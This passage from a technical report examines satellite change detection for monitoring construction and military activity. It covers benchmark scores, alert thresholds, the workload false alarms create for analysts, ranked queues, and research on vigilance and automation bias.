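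The disadvantage of attention is the amount of computation it requires. A grid of 64 by 64 locations has 4,096 queries and 4,096 keys, and pairing every query with every key takes nearly 17 million products. Doubling the grid's width and height multiplies that number by 16.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best-known family, reduce computation by processing locations one after another and updating a running summary of those already processed. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of locations. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the computation, which matters for very large images.

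In the LEVIR-CD comparison, ChangeFormer, which uses attention, scored four points higher than the simple Siamese network. But TinyCD came within a point of ChangeFormer using about a fifth of the computation, so newer and larger designs add little on this test.

### Pretraining on unlabelled images

Labels are expensive, but archives hold vast numbers of unlabelled images. Pretraining uses these images to teach an encoder general features before it sees any labelled changes. The training task needs an answer that software can check by itself. In *WATCH*, Greenwell, Crall and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify, pixel by pixel, which of two satellite images came first. This requires the network to detect signs that time has passed, such as a new building. They also trained it to recognise altered copies of the same image and to distinguish images of different places.

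A detector that used only satellite images had a mean F1 of 30.5% on SMART's construction data. One that also received pretrained features and a land cover map reached 36.0%. It received both additions together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

The benefit of pretraining is smaller on LEVIR-CD. BAN scored about one point higher than the smallest version of TieCD but needed nearly 38 times the computation. Pretraining may help more where labels are scarce, as they usually are for military sites, but results on LEVIR-CD can't show whether it does.

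### Following a place over time

It takes more than two images to tell whether a change is unusual. A field that turns from green to brown between two images may have been ploughed, as it is every autumn, or cleared for a building. A longer series of images can show which happened, because a ploughed field turns green again in spring and a building site does not.

BlackSky built a network of this kind for SMART. According to *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025), the network first processes each of ten images separately to find features of the ground, then combines each pixel's features across the dates. For every date, it estimates the probability that construction is under way at that pixel. The software also filters out images with heavy cloud, which would spoil a comparison of only two images.

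Dating a change is harder than finding it. *WATCH* (2026), a study of damage to archaeological sites that shares its name with the system by Greenwell and colleagues, used monthly image series and features from pretrained models. The configuration best at exact dating got the month right for 55% of the changes, and another dated 92.5% of them to within three months. These figures are uncertain because only 117 sites had a known date of disturbance. Dating to within three months may be enough to investigate looting, but it is too imprecise to warn that a column of vehicles has arrived.

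### Describing a change in words

A change map shows where something happened, and the analyst must work out what it was. Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, so a user can ask how many buildings in the north of a town were destroyed and get a written answer.

In *ChangeQuery*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on optical images from before a disaster and radar images from after it, since smoke and cloud often hide the ground in the first days. To produce the training text, their software calculated counts and locations from labelled damage maps, then turned these into descriptions averaging 571 words. Starting from calculated figures is meant to reduce hallucination, the invention of details that the image doesn't support. However, any error in the damage maps passes into the text, where confident wording may make it harder to spot.

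In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned SMART's construction labels into questions and answers. They wrote three for each of 21,837 images, and produced about 2.3 million more by pairing images of the same site. The pairs add training examples but no new construction sites. Ramirez and colleagues want a model that can explain what a site is and what it may become, for example that a finished building is probably a data centre. They present no test results and do not claim that the system is ready for use. Their earlier model, which described military vehicles in radar images, sometimes hallucinated.

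### Detection aboard a satellite

Normally a satellite sends its images to the ground, where computers correct and align them before any comparison. Inzerillo and colleagues put the delay at several hours to several days. A satellite that compared the images itself could report a change much sooner and would have less data to send.

Change detection on board a satellite would have to work with unaligned images. Aligning them fully requires a model of the terrain's height, which the satellite is unlikely to carry or have the computing power to use. Inzerillo and colleagues therefore use a network that estimates one geometric transformation for the whole image, covering shift, rotation, scale and perspective. The network makes a rough estimate at a quarter of the full resolution, then refines it at half and full resolution. A single transformation treats the ground as flat, so hilltops and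 roofs can remain misaligned.

The remaining alignment errors make change detection much worse. With perfectly aligned images, the larger version of TieCD scored 91.6% on LEVIR-CD. When the researchers distorted one image in each pair and had the network realign it, the score fell to 70.3%. A far heavier alignment method raised it only to 71.2%. The researchers simulated these distortions because they knew of no large public set of uncorrected satellite images for change detection, and they acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce real distortions.

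The satellite must also store an old image of every place it monitors. Compressing the images to about 3 bits per pixel, an eighth of their original size, hardly affected the score, but below 0.1 bits per pixel the score fell by ten points. The whole system processed about 685,000 pixels a second on a small 15-watt computer on the ground. At that speed, an image of an area ten kilometres square, with half-metre pixels, would take about ten minutes to process.

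### Why benchmark scores flatter detectors

LEVIR-CD's pairs cover at most 167 square kilometres in total, less than half the area of the single region around Dubai that SMART used. A network can score well on them without having been trained on many kinds of terrain, building or weather. The test also supplies suitable pairs of images, while an agency's software has to find usable images when some are cloudy, taken at an angle or missing.

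Test sets tend to contain a lot of change, because a network learns little about what change looks like from image pairs without any. In the data that Sun and colleagues assembled, 21% of the labelled buildings are damaged or destroyed. An agency that monitors a quiet border may wait months for one relevant change. A detector that finds 90% of changed pixels and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others has an F1 of 0.90 if 5% of all pixels have changed, but only 0.15 if 0.05% have.

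Military subjects are scarce in training datasets. Sun and colleagues argue that existing datasets concentrate on natural disasters and neglect man-made destruction, which is more scattered and irregular than the damage from a flood or fire. Their dataset covers fifteen events, including two armed conflicts and an explosion at a barracks in Equatorial Guinea. Its labels record damage to buildings but not trenches, vehicles or a newly occupied gravel lot, so a good score would not show that a model can find these.

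### SMART's search for heavy construction

SMART came closer to real monitoring. IARPA wanted "global alerting for changes of interest" and chose heavy construction as the first case. Kitware, the software company that led one of the teams, says in its *GeoWATCH Overview* that five teams competed. Each system received only the boundaries of a region and a time period, and had to find its own images, outline every construction site and estimate when work began and ended.

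The main dataset covered more than 4,600 square kilometres in 25 regions worldwide, from January 2014 to August 2021. IARPA's evaluators kept eight regions secret for testing. Sites had to be larger than 8,000 square metres, the area of a square about 89 metres on a side. A square that size is only three pixels across in a Landsat image and nine in a sharper image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite. The teams could also use commercial images with pixels of half a metre or less, but these often arrived months apart.

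People found the images hard to label. Official records of building projects were often incomplete, so the annotators searched more than seven years of images by eye. When two groups independently labelled the same 50 sites, their agreement on the boundaries and phases of construction was substantial on average, but not perfect. IARPA had wanted to divide construction into finer phases but dropped them because people could not identify them reliably in the available images.

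*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step search by Kitware's system. The system first looked for candidates at 10-metre resolution and discarded any outline smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. It then examined the rest at 2-metre resolution and rejected those that showed neither site preparation nor active building.

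Greenwell and colleagues published detailed scores for an earlier stage of this work, a wide-area search that used only free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. Here F1 is calculated over whole sites instead of pixels. The table gives their best version's scores for four of the 17 regions and the mean of all 17.

| Region | F1 (%) | Share of construction-free area wrongly outlined (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
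| Bahrain | 71.0 | 11.5 | 96.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 62.6 | 5.9 | 98.3 |
| One US region | 7.6 | 1.1 | 99.7 |
| Peru | 0.0 | 0.4 | 97.8 |
| Mean of 17 regions | 43.1 | 2.5 | 98.0 |

AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random spot with construction higher than a random spot without it. The system's mean AUC was 98%, but it correctly identified no sites in Peru. Construction is so rare that even if only a small fraction of empty ground scores high, there can be more high-scoring empty ground than real construction. Some regions also have few sites, so a handful of errors can change their F1 substantially.

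F1 can also mislead, because it counts each false detection once, however large it is. Bahrain had the best F1 but also the largest share of ground wrongly outlined. Goldberg and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false area alongside F1. At the mean false area of 2.5%, an analyst would have to dismiss about 10 square kilometres of false detections in a region the size of the one around Dubai.

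The mean F1 of 43.1% is less than half of what the best networks reach on LEVIR-CD, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because F1 is calculated over sites in SMART and over pixels in LEVIR-CD. Sharper images might also have raised the SMART score. On the other hand, the number of regions matches the 17 that IARPA released for training and validation, so the score probably doesn't come from the eight secret ones. Crall and colleagues show that Kitware's F1 on the secret regions rose over 18 months of outside evaluation, but they plot the scores without giving the values.

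Greenwell and colleagues gave the system eleven images to judge one date, spread over the three years before it and the three years after. The version that Crall and colleagues describe averaged each sensor's images over a whole year before the wide search. Both choices suit building projects that take two years on average, but a warning system has to judge the present without later images, and a yearly average would erase trucks that stayed for a week. Goldberg and colleagues planned to test systems on images that arrive in small batches, as they do in real use. SMART later added short-lived events such as festivals, which are more like the trucks, but neither Goldberg and colleagues nor Kitware's overview reports scores for these events.

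IARPA designed the programme's third and final phase to move its search methods into other government programmes. When BlackSky won a contract for that phase, the company said tools it had developed under SMART were already analysing more than 20% of the Earth's surface (Via Satellite, 2024). McVicar and colleagues at BlackSky later published pictures of sites the company's network had outlined in Florida and New Zealand. They gave no recall or precision, so outsiders cannot tell how many sites the network missed.

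## Turning change scores into alerts that analysts have time to check

The threshold the operator sets determines how many real changes the system flags and how many false alerts it raises. Checking the false alerts can take far more time than the analysts have.

### A million tiles a day

Suppose a system scores 1,000,000 tiles a day and 20 of them contain a relevant change. With a lenient threshold, the system has a recall of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.001, so it flags 19 of those 20 tiles and about 1,000 others. A stricter threshold lowers the recall to 0.80 and the false alarm rate to 0.0001, so the system flags 16 of the 20 and about 100 others.

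Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is correct, which is the precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all tiles that have changed and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that raise an alert without a relevant change. For the two thresholds this gives

lenient: 0.95 × 0.00002 / (0.95 × 0.00002 + 0.001 × 0.99998) = 0.000019 / 0.001019 ≈ 1.9%

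strict: 0.80 × 0.00002 / (0.80 × 0.00002 + 0.0001 × 0.99998) = 0.000016 / 0.000116 ≈ 14%

Before anyone looks at the images, the odds that a given tile has changed are about 1 to 50,000. By the same rule, an alert multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false alarm rate. That ratio is 950 for the lenient threshold and 8,000 for the strict one. For half of all alerts to be correct, it would have to be about 50,000. With a recall of 0.80, the detector could then raise no more than 16 false alerts in a million tiles.

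Precision also depends on how many tiles actually change. If an army mobilises and 2,000 tiles change in a day, the same detector at the strict threshold produces 1,600 true alerts and still about 100 false ones, so its precision is 94%. Precision measured during a crisis therefore overstates precision in quiet months.

### From alerts to hours

How long a false alert takes to dismiss is rarely published. Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, give times for a civilian task, the search for methane leaks in images from a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. Their analysts estimated that they needed about 10 minutes to reject a false alarm and 26 minutes to confirm a plume of gas and draw its outline. Applied to the million tiles, those times give the following workload:

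| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 16 |
| Missed changes | 1 | 4 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 14% |
| Hours a day on false alerts | 171 | 17 |
| Hours a day on all alerts | 179 | 24 |

Three analysts working eight hours each would have barely enough time to check the alerts from the strict threshold. The lenient threshold would find three more changes but require more than 22 analysts.

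Ten minutes is probably a high estimate for the average false alert, because it covers ambiguous cases, in which the analyst studies sharper images of the site and earlier scenes, and leaves out alerts that an analyst can reject at a glance. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) cites a far quicker military example, an earlier search of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China in which checking some 2,100 candidate sites took 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, checking 1,000 false alerts would take 20 minutes.

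An analyst can recognise the distinctive layout of a missile site almost immediately, but may need to look more closely at a few dark shapes on gravel. If an analyst dismissed nine in ten false alerts in five seconds each and spent ten minutes on each of the rest, reviewing the false alerts from the lenient threshold would take about 18 hours a day. An agency would have to time its own analysts to know where it falls in this range.

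A realistic test would also have to count false alerts on whole images instead of selected test tiles. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, which describes the United Nations methane alert system (2025), reports that about 80% of the pixels the software marked on test tiles were correct. On 200 full scenes, the software found 207 plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alarms, so 12% of its detections were correct. The two percentages are not directly comparable because one counts pixels and the other counts plumes, but the developers attribute many of the false alarms to cities, roads and mountains that were scarce in the training data. More than half of the scenes contained a known plume, so precision could be lower in daily use if plumes are rarer there.

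Some apparent false alarms are real detections. In *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026), a detector flagged 1,513 plumes in 20,000 scenes that were supposed to have none, and further checks suggested that 355 of those plumes were genuine.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

If p is the probability that a tile contains a relevant change, C_false the cost of checking a false alert and C_miss the cost of missing a change, then raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alert is worth raising when

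(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the cost rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should check any tile with a probability of change above 1 in 1,001, even though nearly all of those checks will find nothing.

When choosing between two thresholds, the extra alerts matter more than the average precision. Moving from the strict to the lenient threshold adds 3 true alerts and 900 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 300 false alarms. At ten minutes per check, analysts would spend about 50 hours for each additional change they found. That would be well worth it for warning of an attack, but not for finding a new garden shed. Few officials would want to put a number on the harm from a missed mobilisation, but anyone who picks the strict threshold to save analysts' time implies that it is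 less than the harm from 300 wasted checks.

The rule requires a true probability, and a change score usually isn't one. Suppose a network's scores matched the true probabilities during training, when 5% of tiles had changed. A score of 0.9 then meant odds of 9 to 1 that a tile had changed. In the million-tile example, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 50,000 instead of 1 to 19, about 2,600 times lower. The same score now means odds of about 9 to 2,600, or a probability of about 0.3%. This correction is valid only if changed and unchanged tiles each look as they did in training.

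### When alerts outnumber hours

The cost rule treats each alert separately, as if an analyst were always available to open it. When analysts have a fixed number of hours, opening one alert means leaving another closed, so a false alert does harm by taking up ten minutes in which the analyst could have found a real change.

If the three analysts switch to the lenient threshold and open its 1,019 alerts in order of arrival, they will get through about 137 in 24 hours of work. Those will include two or three of the 19 real changes flagged, compared with the 16 they found using the strict threshold. The detector's recall rises from 80% to 95%, but the share of real changes that an analyst sees falls from 80% to about 13%.

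A ranked queue avoids this loss. If analysts open the highest scores first, they begin with the same 116 alerts that the strict threshold would have sent, and find the same 16 changes before their time runs out. The threshold matters much less than the order. Ideally, the queue would rank alerts by the probability of a change multiplied by the harm from missing it, divided by the minutes needed to check. An alert with a 2% chance of showing a mobile missile launcher could then come before one with a 20% chance of showing a new warehouse.

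Better ranking can greatly increase the number of real detections that analysts find in the same number of checks. Růžička and colleagues compared ranking methane plume candidates by the neural network's confidence with ranking them by how well the light passing through the suspected plume matched methane's known signature. Ranking by the match yielded 71% more plumes in the first 1,000 inspections. They also ran a daily service that sent analysts only the candidates with the closest match. In its first three months, it sent 43 correct alerts, one incorrect one and two that the analysts could not clearly classify. Sending only the closest matches meant that the service missed many smaller plumes.

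Medical researchers have studied ranked queues in more detail. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulates a queue based on a Hamburg hospital, in which software moves X-rays with suspected urgent findings to the front. The average wait for a report on a collapsed lung fell from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest wait rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 because the software missed some cases, which sank to the bottom. With a more lenient threshold, the software missed fewer cases, but the longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes. Moving any X-ray to the front after a maximum waiting time brought the longest wait down to 979 minutes, with an average of 39.

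That remedy works only if staff can keep up. The simulated radiologists cleared the whole list once a day, but the three analysts with the lenient threshold receive about seven and a half times as much work as they can do. Under a maximum waiting time, old alerts would soon fill the front of their queue and push new ones back. In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) calculate that ranking saves the most time when readers are busy and short-staffed, but their model assumes that readers can handle all the incoming work. When they can't, the backlog grows every day and the lowest-ranked alerts are never opened.

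The system can also stop flagging a change before anyone has reviewed it. Suppose nobody opens Thursday's alert about the fourteen trucks, and the system uses Thursday's image as the baseline for Friday. If the trucks are still there on Friday, they appear in both images, and the system doesn't issue a second alert. The operator can prevent this by keeping the old baseline until someone has dealt with the alert.

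The record should also distinguish "not reviewed" from "no change". In the United Nations system, analysts mark the real plumes in a scene and then delete the rest of the detections with one click. This is quick, but it could make an alert that nobody examined look the same as one that an analyst rejected. Keeping unopened alerts also lets the operator check a random sample of them later to estimate how many real changes went unreviewed.

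### Reviews before the last target

A team working through a ranked queue needs to know how far down the last real target is. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection*, measured this for small anti-personnel mines in a drone image. The task was to find a known object in one image, without a baseline for comparison, but the queue works the same way. The image showed seven mines, which covered only 248 of its 5.9 million pixels.

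Each method compared each pixel's colours, recorded in 272 narrow bands, with a measured sample of the mine's colours. It then proposed six locations at a time. A simulated reviewer that was always right confirmed or rejected them, and the method added the colours of any confirmed mines to its description of the target. The table shows how many locations the reviewer had inspected at each stage.

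| Method | First mine | Five mines | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coherence estimator | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Constrained energy minimisation | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Matched filter | 16 | 27 | 38 |
| Spectral angle | 1 | 9 | 2,897 |
| Spectral angle, average colour removed | 3 | 136 | 4,558 |

If an analyst spent one minute on each location, reviewing the best method's alerts would take nine minutes and reviewing the worst method's would take 76 hours. Much of this difference does not show up in standard scores. The first three methods all had an AUC above 0.99, yet the matched filter required four times as many reviews as the best method.

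Early results can mislead a team about when to stop reviewing. The plain spectral angle method found five mines in nine reviews, then needed thousands more to find the last one. The matched filter found nothing in its first twelve reviews, so a team that gave up after those two batches would have rejected a method that found all seven mines within 38 reviews. Lekhak and colleagues suggest stopping at a fixed budget, at a calibrated score, or after a long run without a find. None of these rules guarantees that every mine has been found, and a real team doesn't know how many there are. The results also come from a single scene and assume a reviewer who never tires or makes a mistake.

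### Waiting for a second image

One way to remove false alerts is to wait for another image and raise an alert only if the change appears in both. If the errors in the two images are independent, the lenient threshold's false alarm rate falls from 0.001 to 0.001², or one in a million, and its recall falls from 0.95 to 0.95², or about 0.90. The system would then send 18 true alerts and one false alert a day, a precision of 95%.

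That calculation is too optimistic, because many causes of false alerts persist. If a cloud shadow darkened part of the baseline, every later image will differ from it there. If an error in the terrain model makes a roof appear out of place, the roof will appear out of place again in images taken from the same angle. If only a tenth of the 1,000 false alerts recur in these ways, about 100 remain instead of one, and precision is 15% instead of 95%.

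In *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack*, Palm, Alves and colleagues (2022) looked for military vehicles under trees in a Swedish forest, using a radar whose waves are long enough to pass through the leaves. Their baseline was the median of eight images at each pixel. A vehicle that appeared in two of the eight hardly affected the median, so the baseline showed mostly empty forest. Over 24 images, the software found 579 of 600 vehicles, with 22 false alarms.

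Ten of those 22 false alarms came from the same kind of radar artefact. Palm and colleagues argue that these shouldn't count as false alarms, but an analyst would still have to check them. One image accounted for 10 of the 21 missed vehicles and 6 of the false alarms. An earlier method, described in *Autoregressive Model for Multi-Pass SAR Change Detection Based on Image Stacks* (2022), raised 33 false alarms on the same forest data, 24 of them linked to two images. Because false alarms can cluster like this, an average of about one per image would be a poor guide to the workload on a bad day.

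Confirming alerts also delays them. Restor, a platform for restoration projects, gives its users vegetation alerts from a system that tracks each anomaly over several observations before confirming it. The satellites return every two to four days in the tropics, cloud can delay a usable image further, and processing adds another two or three days. A week's delay matters little when the change is a felled forest, but trucks in a military image may have left by then. An operator could send the highest-scoring alerts immediately and hold only the doubtful ones for confirmation.

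Software can learn to filter out repeated errors. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) reports that about 60% of one detector's false alarms were small, compact shapes without the spread that wind gives a real plume, and another 20% came from cloud. A filter against small, compact shapes would be unsuitable in a search for trucks because it could remove the trucks too. The detector's developers offer a sensitive mode for screening by people and a stricter mode for official reports, where every detection must be defensible.

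Averaging several networks can remove errors that differ between them. The United Nations developers trained five networks from different random starting points. In their full-scene test, a single network raised 3,565 false alarms on average. Averaging all five cut this to 1,501, while the number of plumes found fell only from 213 to 207. The remaining false alarms show that networks trained on the same images still make many of the same mistakes.

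### Grouping alerts and adjusting thresholds

One event often raises several alerts. The fourteen trucks might cover three tiles, and a new building site might cover fifty. Merging neighbouring alerts lets the analyst deal with the event once.

Cannaday and colleagues cite an earlier missile search in which grouping reduced 93,000 raw detections to about 2,100 candidates. With a newer network, they got down to 354 candidates, including all 16 known sites. They then searched each candidate for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. One way of combining these clues kept all 16 sites with 39 false alarms, and another kept 15 sites with 11. They tried more than 200 combinations and reported the best ones for this area, so results elsewhere would probably be worse.

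Grouping can also hide changes. If software groups the trucks with a large building site next door, an analyst may recognise the construction and close the alert without noticing the trucks. Showing each part of the group separately reduces this risk but uses up some of the time that grouping saved.

Thresholds can also vary from place to place. Suppose half of the 20 daily changes occur in 1,000 tiles around known bases. Using the lenient threshold there and the strict one everywhere else gives, on average, 17.5 true alerts and 101 false ones a day, compared with 16 and 100 for the strict threshold alone. This adds 1.5 true alerts for only one more false alert because 1% of the tiles near the bases change each day, compared with 0.001% elsewhere.

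A threshold can also depend on each place's history. *DIST ALERT*, a vegetation alert system from the University of Maryland's GLAD lab, compares each new observation with cloud-free observations from the same time of year in the previous three years. If a field is ploughed every October, bare soil there looks normal in October but unusual in May. If a military system used the same method, an adversary who exercises at the same site every spring could make preparations for an attack look routine.

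Favouring known sites makes it harder to find new ones. Růžička and colleagues warn that analysts short of time look hardest where they have found plumes before. When the researchers ran their software on two years of archived images, it found 157 plumes that people had missed, some in new regions. The United Nations developers left location out of their network, even though including it slightly improved the test scores, because they feared that the network would memorise old leaks and do badly in new areas.

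### Tip and cue

An alert from one sensor can direct another to take a closer look, an arrangement called tip and cue. A radar satellite that covers a wide area through cloud might detect a change, and an optical satellite with sharper images might then photograph the spot.

Suppose the second sensor confirms 90% of the real changes and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alerts. It would confirm 17 true and 50 false alerts from the lenient threshold's 1,019, a precision of about 25%, and 14 true and 5 false alerts from the strict threshold's 116, a precision of about 74%. The lenient threshold keeps three more real changes but needs almost nine times as many follow-up images, each of which takes satellite time from other tasks.

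Images from two different sensors are less likely to share an error than two images from the same sensor. Wet soil, for example, may alter a radar echo without looking like trucks in a photograph. Civilian forest monitors rely on this. Global Forest Watch's *Integrated deforestation alerts* gives its highest confidence level to places where at least two alert systems detect a change. But a second sensor can't remove false alerts caused by real but irrelevant changes, such as a building contractor's trucks on the gravel, because both sensors will correctly show the trucks.

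A delay before the second look can make the result hard to interpret. The methane service detected a very large leak on 24 February 2026 in an image taken three days earlier, and another team directed a sharper satellite, Tanager-1, to the site. It passed over on 27 February and detected no plume. Růžička and colleagues conclude that the leak had stopped, which is plausible given how well the first image matched methane. An empty gravel lot six days after an alert would be more ambiguous, since the trucks could have left or the first detection could have been wrong.

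## How analysts use alerts and how false alarms change their behaviour

A team that opens 116 alerts a day and finds nothing of interest in 100 of them will probably not examine the last as carefully as the first. Psychologists have studied four separate effects relevant to this problem, mostly in laboratories, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Attention declines during a long watch. People miss more targets when targets are rare. After many false alarms, they respond slowly, weakly or not at all (alert fatigue). They also accept a machine's wrong advice, or take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing has happened (automation bias).

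### Long watches and rare targets

The classic experiment on long watches grew out of worries about wartime radar operators. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They caught fewer double jumps after the first half-hour.

The result applies more directly to live video than to still images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in such experiments appears only briefly, whereas a screening image stays on the display until the viewer moves on. An analyst comparing still images from two different days can likewise look at them again at any time.

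People miss rare targets even when they can look again. The best-known figures come from a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

Analysts reviewing a queue of alerts are searching for rare targets. With the lenient threshold from the million-tile example, only 1.9% of alerts are real. If analysts missed 30% of those, they would recognise about 13 of the 19 real changes in the queue, even with enough time to open every alert. With the strict threshold, 14% of alerts are real, and analysts would also recognise 13 changes if they missed three of the 16. Misses during review could therefore cancel the gain from the three extra changes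 that the lenient threshold flags. The volunteers' miss rates may not carry over to trained analysts, who also have alerts to show them where to look.

Training does not seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures can't show how many of the misses are due to rarity, because a tumour or a concealed weapon may also be hard to see.

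Researchers are still studying why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and recorded how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, telling analysts to slow down may not help much, because a person can look at an image for a long time while thinking about something else.

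### Compliance and reliance

An analyst may act when a detector sends an alert, for example by opening the flagged images. She may also leave a place alone because the detector has sent no alert. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call the first tendency compliance and the second reliance in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*.

In theory, compliance should depend on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, while reliance should depend on the share of tiles without alerts in which nothing relevant has happened. False alarms lower precision but hardly affect the second share, so they should mainly damage compliance. Misses should mainly damage reliance because they make the absence of an alert less trustworthy, but an alert from a system that misses a lot can still be almost certain to be right.

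Because relevant changes are rare, analysts encounter false alerts far more often than missed changes. With the strict threshold, the system raises no alert on 999,884 tiles a day, and four of them contain a relevant change. That is only about one in 250,000 of these tiles, although the system misses one relevant change in five. An analyst who spot-checked a hundred tiles without alerts every working day would need about ten years to find one miss, but would see a false alert within minutes of reviewing alerts. Analysts therefore learn from daily experience to doubt alerts and to assume that tiles without one contain no relevant change, however many changes the system misses.

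### An experiment with false alarms and misses

False alarms weaken people's response to the next warning. Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, studied this "cry wolf" effect in experiments where he threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they were less afraid. But fear is only loosely related to how carefully someone examines an image.

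*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) measured behaviour more directly. In the experiment, 32 American students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when its reading left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials, and in half of these the imaginary system that the gauge monitored actually failed.

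One group worked without help, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. The third group's alert announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were correct. The fourth group's alert never raised a false alarm but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance which kind of error to expect. Sensitivity in the table is a standard measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings, with higher values being better.

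| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond to a failure the aid announced | 0.91 (no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with a correct alert | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Accepted a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Accepted a miss | – | – | – | 5% |

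The students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect aid, and nearly twice as long as those with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, so they were not ignoring them. They checked the gauge before each answer but still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

The students whose aid missed failures trusted its alerts completely. When it gave no alert, they watched the gauge themselves and caught nearly all the failures it had missed. But they knew that their aid missed 80% of failures. An imagery analyst whose system is wrong about only one in 250,000 of the tiles it doesn't flag has no such warning that those tiles need checking.

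The results so far fit Meyer's distinction, but those from the joystick task did not. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the ball while the aid was silent. But their average tracking error before any alert was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none, so they were evidently still checking the gauge. The group whose aid missed failures had an error of 182, and the difference between the two groups with faulty aids could have been due to chance.

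False alarms therefore damaged reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole system as faulty. Frequent interruptions may also have disrupted the tracking. An earlier study of simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had similar results. It tracked pilots' eyes and, according to Dixon and colleagues, found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze back to the gauges, though there were too few pilots for firm conclusions. Evidence that misses affect compliance is mixed. They had no effect among the students, but other research has found a small one.

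In some jobs it would be useful for operators to rely less on an automated system, because a suspicious operator checks for what it missed. An analyst with a million tiles has too many to check, so she can only open alerts more slowly or less carefully, and the changes the system missed remain undetected.

### What radar analysts did with cues

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues write that over-reliance on automation is a recognised source of bad outcomes in many fields. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a widely cited 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Much of this research comes from aviation and medicine. Experiments with working imagery analysts are scarce, but a group at the University of Haifa published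 two.

The first study, *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007), tested 12 radar image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and the analysts clicked on everything they took for a target. In half of the blocks, red rectangles marked suspected targets, as target recognition software would. The researchers told the analysts what share of these cues was correct. The table compares each block with cues to a similar block without them.

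| Share of cues that were correct | Targets marked, with cues | Targets marked, without cues | Other objects marked, with cues | Other objects marked, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

Analysts marked more targets and more other objects when the cues were good, and fewer of both when the cues were poor. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change measurably, though with only 12 people the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest change. The cues changed how much evidence the analysts required before they called something a target.

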